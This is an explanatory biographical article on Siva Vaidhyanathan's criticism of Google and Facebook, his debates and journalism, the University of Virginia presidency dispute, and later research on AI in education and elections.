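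Technology Liberation Front calls this a "Politburo Project" and argues that central planners would never have invented Wikipedia. Morozov thinks the plan is laudable but notes that it would do little about the surveillance Vaidhyanathan describes elsewhere in the book.

No government took up the full plan. The Digital Public Library of America, whose board he joined in 2012, is a smaller, national version of it. HathiTrust, a partnership founded in 2008, also resembles the plan. Its research libraries pool and preserve their digital copies, most of which Google made. HathiTrust supports his view that libraries should be the long-term custodians, but it also supports Courant's position, since the libraries would have had much less to preserve without Google.

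### "Don't be evil"

In a debate in New York on November 18, 2008, Vaidhyanathan argued for the motion that Google violates its motto, "Don't be evil." The transcript is in Open to Debate's *Google Violates Its "Don't Be Evil" Motto*. On his side, the law professor Randal Picker argued that Google used its market power to raise the price of advertisements, and the computer scientist Harry Lewis condemned the company for censoring search results in China.

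Vaidhyanathan judged Google against the seven deadly sins. He counted the free massages at its headquarters as lust and the unlimited food as gluttony. His serious charge was pride, because, he argued, no ordinary company sets out to organize the world's information. In closing, he said he had no objection to Google making money but objected to its claim to be good, which he called a "cynical marketing ploy."

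Jim Harper of the Cato Institute answered that "evil" describes Hitler and Stalin, not a company with flaws. The investor Esther Dyson thought that Chinese users who could look up criticism of George Bush would start to ask about their own leaders. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor, defended the motto because it lets an employee ask in a meeting whether a plan is evil.

Before the debate, 21 percent of the audience supported the motion, 31 percent opposed it and 48 percent were undecided. Afterward each side had 47 percent. Vaidhyanathan's team won under the rules because it had gained more votes.

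Morozov later pointed out that the motto began as a narrow promise to keep paid advertisements out of search results, and he criticized the book for saying little about this origin. If the motto meant only that, neither Chinese censorship nor the massages broke it.

### How Facebook damages deliberation

Vaidhyanathan won a second debate in the same series in April 2012. He and the activist Eli Pariser argued that the internet is closing people's minds about politics, and Morozov was among their opponents. Shore Fire Media (2012), the series' publicist, reported that the pair had changed the minds of 25 percent of the audience. Pariser had popularized the term "filter bubble" for the narrow range of views that personalized services may show each user, an idea that also appears in *Antisocial Media*.

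*Antisocial Media* describes Facebook as a series of machines, including ones for pleasure, surveillance, attention, protest, politics and disinformation (Inforrm, 2018). Vaidhyanathan acknowledges that it gives users real pleasure and helps protesters find one another. He describes deliberation as a slower process in which citizens who disagree work from shared facts toward a decision.

His argument starts with Facebook's scale. By 2018 more than two billion people used it, in so many languages that no staff could check what they posted. Software therefore selects what each person sees, and it favors posts likely to attract clicks, comments and shares. As a result, posts that delight or infuriate people reach more users than careful ones. Since the software also learns from what users and their friends have liked before, he thinks people see less and less that challenges them.

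Vaidhyanathan thinks advertising makes this worse. Facebook lets a campaign choose its audience by location, interests and behavior, so it can send different messages to different small groups. Opponents and journalists cannot rebut an advertisement they never see. Facebook partly answered this complaint in 2018 by opening a public archive of political advertisements.

Vaidhyanathan does not think Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, meant harm. Kennedy (2018), in *Facing up to the damage wrought by Facebook*, quotes his view that Zuckerberg has "a vibrant moral passion" but no historical sense of what people do to each other. This is again a charge of techno-fundamentalism, because Zuckerberg assumes that connecting people will improve them.

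### Cambridge Analytica and the remedies

Cambridge Analytica was a political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. It had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly through a personality quiz that also collected information about the friends of people who took it. The firm boasted that it could predict voters' personalities and tailor messages to them.

Vaidhyanathan thinks Cambridge Analytica's boast about its personality profiles was mostly salesmanship. He finds no good evidence that the profiles influenced voters, and he argues that campaigns hardly needed them because Facebook's own ad-targeting tools were better. He considers the real scandal to be that Facebook had let many outside developers collect data on users' friends.

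Later evidence mostly supports him. In October 2020 the UK Information Commissioner's Office reported that the firm had relied largely on common methods, and that some of its own staff had doubted them. Personality targeting may still have some effect. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) found that advertisements matched to people's personalities drew up to 50 percent more purchases, but those advertisements sold products such as cosmetics, which is very different from changing votes.

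Vaidhyanathan doesn't expect individual users to solve the problem by quitting. He wants stronger privacy laws like Europe's, antitrust action to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook, and more support for institutions that help people think together, such as libraries, universities and serious journalism. The antitrust effort failed in court in November 2025, when a federal judge ruled that the US government had not shown that Meta, Facebook's parent company, currently held a monopoly, partly because it now competes with TikTok and YouTube. It isn't clear that a breakup would have helped deliberation, since an independent Instagram could rank posts in the same way.

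### What later research found

Reviewers disagreed about whether *Antisocial Media* was fair. One reviewer quoted on its Book Marks page called its criticism "sharp but even-handed." Robert Gorwa, in *The Last of the Unicorns* for the Los Angeles Review of Books, thought the book blamed a single company for too much and tended to present its evidence one-sidedly. Later experiments have tested several steps of the book's argument separately and give Gorwa some support.

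Vaidhyanathan's claim about ranking has held up well. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one. The engagement-based feed showed more angry posts and more hostility toward political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. The study examined Twitter rather than Facebook, but the mechanism is the one he describes.

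The filter bubble idea has held up less well. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023), working with Meta during the 2020 election, showed about 23,000 Facebook users roughly a third fewer posts from like-minded sources and found no measurable change in their political attitudes. Targeted advertising also seems to have less effect than Vaidhyanathan feared. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements from tens of thousands of users' feeds for six weeks before the same election and found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout.

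Evidence on whether feeds polarize people is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months in 2020. Those users spent much less time on the platforms but became no less polarized. Facebook was using emergency measures against misinformation for part of that period, so its normal feed may have been unusually mild.

Two studies of X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser tool to move posts hostile to the other party or to democracy up or down in people's feeds. After ten days, this shifted users' feelings toward the other party by about two points on a hundred-point scale. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that turning on X's ranked feed moved users' opinions on some issues to the right, but turning it off did not move them back. Neither turning the feed on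 nor turning it off significantly affected how much users disliked the other party.

These results don't support the claim that Facebook is a main cause of political division in the United States, but they do show that a feed can change political attitudes at least a little. They are an imperfect test of *Antisocial Media*, because a few weeks with a different feed cannot show what a country's politics would be like if Facebook had never existed. American experiments are also weak evidence about places where Facebook was nearly the whole internet. The book discusses one such place, Myanmar, and the evidence there supports Vaidhyanathan's criticism. A report that Facebook itself commissioned concluded in 2018 that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

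## Journalism and writing on artificial intelligence

Vaidhyanathan left newspapers in 1993 but kept writing for general readers. From 2003 to 2008 he ran Sivacracy.net, a group blog about society, education, copyright and technology. He said goodbye to it in a YouTube video in September 2008, a year after starting his blog about Google.

The University of Virginia lists more than a dozen newspapers and magazines that have published him, including The New York Times, The New Yorker, Slate, Dissent and the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He has also written for Wired. Much of this work is about the companies he covers in his books, or the owners of those companies. In The Nation, he asked in December 2016 whether Barack Obama had been Silicon Valley's president, and wrote in December 2023 that Elon Musk threatened democracy by taking over communications infrastructure. Musk controlled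 the social network X and Starlink, a satellite internet service that Ukraine's army depended on. But Ukraine's government had asked for Starlink, and no public network was ready to do the job. Libraries were in a similar position when they let Google scan their books.

Vaidhyanathan wrote an article for The Signal about Meta's plans for the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Meta has since lost more than $70 billion on the division responsible for it.

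Vaidhyanathan has been a columnist for The Guardian. He was writing for the paper by October 2021 and again in May 2023. His university profile lists him as "currently a regular columnist" there, but the profile is undated, so it is unclear whether he still has the column in late 2026.

Vaidhyanathan discussed early social networks on *The Daily Show with Jon Stewart* in 2006. He appears in documentaries including *Freedom of Expression* (2007), *Inside the Mind of Google* (2009) and *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2013). An actor played him in *Privacy*, a 2016 production at the Public Theater in New York.

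### The Facebook whistleblower

On October 5, 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about internal documents she had copied before leaving the company. She had already given them to The Wall Street Journal and federal regulators. Three days later, The Guardian published Vaidhyanathan's column under the headline "Facebook has just suffered its most devastating PR catastrophe yet."

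Haugen's documents gave new support to the argument of *Antisocial Media*. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to give more weight to comments and reshares, saying it wanted to encourage contact between friends. Its own researchers later warned that publishers and political parties were responding with angrier posts. Vaidhyanathan had described much the same mechanism in 2018, but he had to infer it from outside the company, whereas Facebook's staff had far better data.

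The best-known document was about Instagram. On one slide, researchers told colleagues that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries. It added that for eleven of the twelve problems in the survey, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. The researchers had asked the girls for their own impressions, so neither reading establishes what Instagram caused.

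It is also doubtful that this was Facebook's worst catastrophe, though editors usually write a newspaper's headlines, so the superlative may not be Vaidhyanathan's. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion. Haugen's disclosures brought no comparable penalty at the time, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, kept adding users. The disclosures' legal effect came later, in October 2023, when more than thirty states sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had designed its apps to keep young people hooked and had misled the public about the harm.

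### Universities and the Trump administration

Vaidhyanathan also writes about the institutions he wants to strengthen against big tech, above all public universities. In a 2015 essay for The Baffler, he calls elite higher education a "Veblen good," the economists' term for a product that people want more when it costs more, because the price signals prestige. Elite colleges therefore have little reason to compete by charging less. His old department published an extract from the essay in UT AMS's *Alumni Research* (2015).

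There is some evidence for this. Ursinus College in Pennsylvania raised its tuition and fees by 17.6 percent in 2000 and received about 200 more applications the next year. But it also raised student aid by nearly 20 percent, so many of its students did not pay the higher price. This suggests that families take a high list price as a sign of quality, but it does not show that they like paying it.

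James Ryan, the president of Vaidhyanathan's own university, the University of Virginia, resigned on June 27, 2025, under pressure from the Trump administration. In *UVA President James Ryan Caved to MAGA—and They Forced Him Out Anyway*, published in The New Republic, Vaidhyanathan argues that Ryan's fate shows universities cannot protect themselves by complying.

His account begins in March 2025, when Ryan and the university's board ended its diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, although courts were still considering challenges to the executive order against them. In April the Justice Department wrote that it had received complaints that the university might not have made the changes. Vaidhyanathan says that nobody at the university knew who had complained or what would satisfy the department. According to a New York Times report he cites, the department's only specific demand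 in the final weeks was that Ryan resign.

Vaidhyanathan thinks the administration benefited from leaving DEI undefined, because a university could then never prove that it had stopped doing it, and the public could imagine the worst. His own definition covers help for veterans, foreign students, survivors of sexual violence and students from families without college graduates. One of his examples is a single mother who served two tours in Afghanistan and needs different advice from a nineteen-year-old out of a selective high school. He compares the campaign to Florida's earlier one against "critical race theory," which he says activists and the governor also attacked without defining.

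Citizens cannot argue sensibly about a policy when nobody will tell them what it is. *Antisocial Media* raises the same concern about deliberation, but with a company instead of a government.

The administration argued that programs favoring some racial groups break civil rights law, especially since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. Its allies accused the University of Virginia of keeping such programs under new names. Vaidhyanathan answers that DEI programs "do not deny anyone else an opportunity." That is true of advice for veterans, but he assumes it is also true of programs that select people by race, which is the point in dispute. He also overstates how far the university had gone in ending DEI. The board's March resolution closed the DEI office but let legally permissible programs move elsewhere in the university, so an outsider could reasonably ask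 what had changed. These points don't excuse the administration's demand, which the university had no clear way to meet.

Vaidhyanathan criticizes Ryan for placating conservatives and for ordering what he calls "violent police attacks on peaceful student protesters." He thinks Ryan, a lawyer with loyal alumni behind him, could have dared the board to fire him and might have won. He admits the consequences would have been severe. The government could have withheld research money and student aid or moved against foreign students and staff, and he expected two or three painful years.

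Events since then have partly supported him. In October 2025 the White House asked Virginia and eight other universities to sign a "compact" offering better access to federal money in return for policy commitments, so Ryan's departure had not ended the demands. The university declined, but days later it reached an agreement with the Justice Department, which suspended its investigations in exchange for regular reports and a promise to follow the department's guidance on discrimination. The university paid no fine and kept its eligibility for federal grants. The agreement was a real loss of independence, but it fell far short of the "complete destruction" of American research that the article says would be needed to satisfy the administration.

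### Students and ChatGPT

Vaidhyanathan has written about AI as a teacher as well as a critic. In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote a Guardian column headed "My students are using AI to cheat. Here's why it's a teachable moment." The chatbot runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to process and produce language, and it can write a short essay in seconds. In a course of 120 students, the teaching staff had caught four cases of cheating with AI.

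Vaidhyanathan favored more writing in class and more presentations, where students have to show what they know in person, rather than a ban. He also wanted students and teachers to test AI-written text together for faults. He thought people panicking about cheating were ignoring how badly the systems worked.

That verdict was about 2023 models. By 2026, according to AI Weekly Wrap-Up (2026), a newsletter summarizing Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, several models matched or beat human baselines on PhD-level science questions, competition math and coding. Four in five university students were using AI. A teacher who relies on clumsy prose or obvious mistakes to catch cheating will now miss most of it.

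Even in 2023, the four cases among 120 students were only the ones staff had noticed. Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) tested how often graders miss AI-written work by submitting exam answers under the names of invented psychology students at the University of Reading, in England. The answers were written entirely by GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in March 2023. The graders, who did not know about the test, failed to flag 94 percent of them, and the AI's answers earned higher grades on average than those of real students.

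Vaidhyanathan's classroom methods have held up better than his judgment of the technology. Having students write by hand in class works no matter how good the models become. Checking AI text for errors is now a harder exercise, because errors are rarer and a student may need to know the subject well to find them.

Research since the column suggests that the effect on learning depends heavily on what students ask AI to do. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey math practice with or without help from GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems. On an exam taken without it, they scored 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. A second version, which gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, largely removed this harm.

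Adults can lose out in the same way. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better than those who just had it write the code.

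AI can also teach well. In a Harvard physics course, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a specially designed AI tutor with active classroom teaching, in which students work through problems together. Students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. The trial covered only two lessons and tested students right after each one, so it does not show how much they remembered months later.

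These findings fit Vaidhyanathan's preference for changing assignments rather than banning the technology. They fit less well with any general claim that students who use AI stop thinking.

### "Outsourcing thought"

He has made fewer later statements on AI than his reputation would suggest. On October 15, 2024, he discussed social media and AI in that year's election with Michelle J. Anderson, the president of Brooklyn College, in the college's *Presidential Lecture Series with Siva Vaidhyanathan* (2024). The event's published description does not include his views.

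Meta reported that AI-made content accounted for less than 1 percent of the election and political misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. Conversation with a chatbot may matter more than fake pictures. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had more than two thousand Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the presidential candidates. The version supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a hundred-point scale. However, participants had agreed to talk with it, and few voters would sit through a conversation with a campaign's chatbot.

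Vaidhyanathan spoke about AI to teachers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on April 24, 2025. According to UC Santa Cruz's *The High Cost of Outsourcing Thought* (2025), he examined the ideas behind the rush to deploy generative AI, which produces text, images or other material, and predictive AI, which estimates what is likely to happen, such as which students will drop out. He also considered what both do to "our collective intelligence" and to people's habits of creating things and working together.

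He began with a question that recurs in his criticism of techno-fundamentalism: "What problem do we hope to solve with this suite of technologies?" The talk's subtitle, "On the Ideology of Artificial Intelligence," implies that companies and universities have adopted AI partly out of faith, without first identifying a need. He then asked what people gain and lose, and how the answers should affect the way teachers and students use AI.

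Defenders of AI in education can point out that few students can afford a private tutor, and the Harvard trial suggests that software can do some of a tutor's work. They can also argue that people have always handed mental work to tools, often without the losses that critics predicted. Aimee Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies of calculator use in schools and found that it did not hinder students' mathematical skills, and that those skills improved when students could use calculators in both lessons and tests.

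The comparison with calculators is limited, because a calculator does the arithmetic but the student still has to decide what to calculate. A chatbot can read the question, choose the method and write up the answer, which leaves the student much less to practice. The Turkish experiment is closer to what Vaidhyanathan fears, although the version with hints shows that the damage isn't inevitable.

UC Santa Cruz's list of questions for the talk did not include whether AI could cause human extinction. Vaidhyanathan is not known to have proposed a way to regulate AI or to have said whether companies may train models on copyrighted books.

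The last gap is surprising, given his career. In 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but they disagreed about the wider danger to authors. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge warned that AI could flood the market with competing books, and he ruled for Meta largely because the authors had not presented enough evidence of such harm. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge gave that argument little weight but refused to excuse the company's collection of pirated books, and Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. It is unclear from Vaidhyanathan's earlier work which judge he would agree with, because he defended musicians who sampled without permission but opposed Google when it copied whole libraries without asking.

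The University of Virginia says Vaidhyanathan is writing a three-volume study of AI's consequences, in which he may answer that question. The university gives no title, publisher or publication date.
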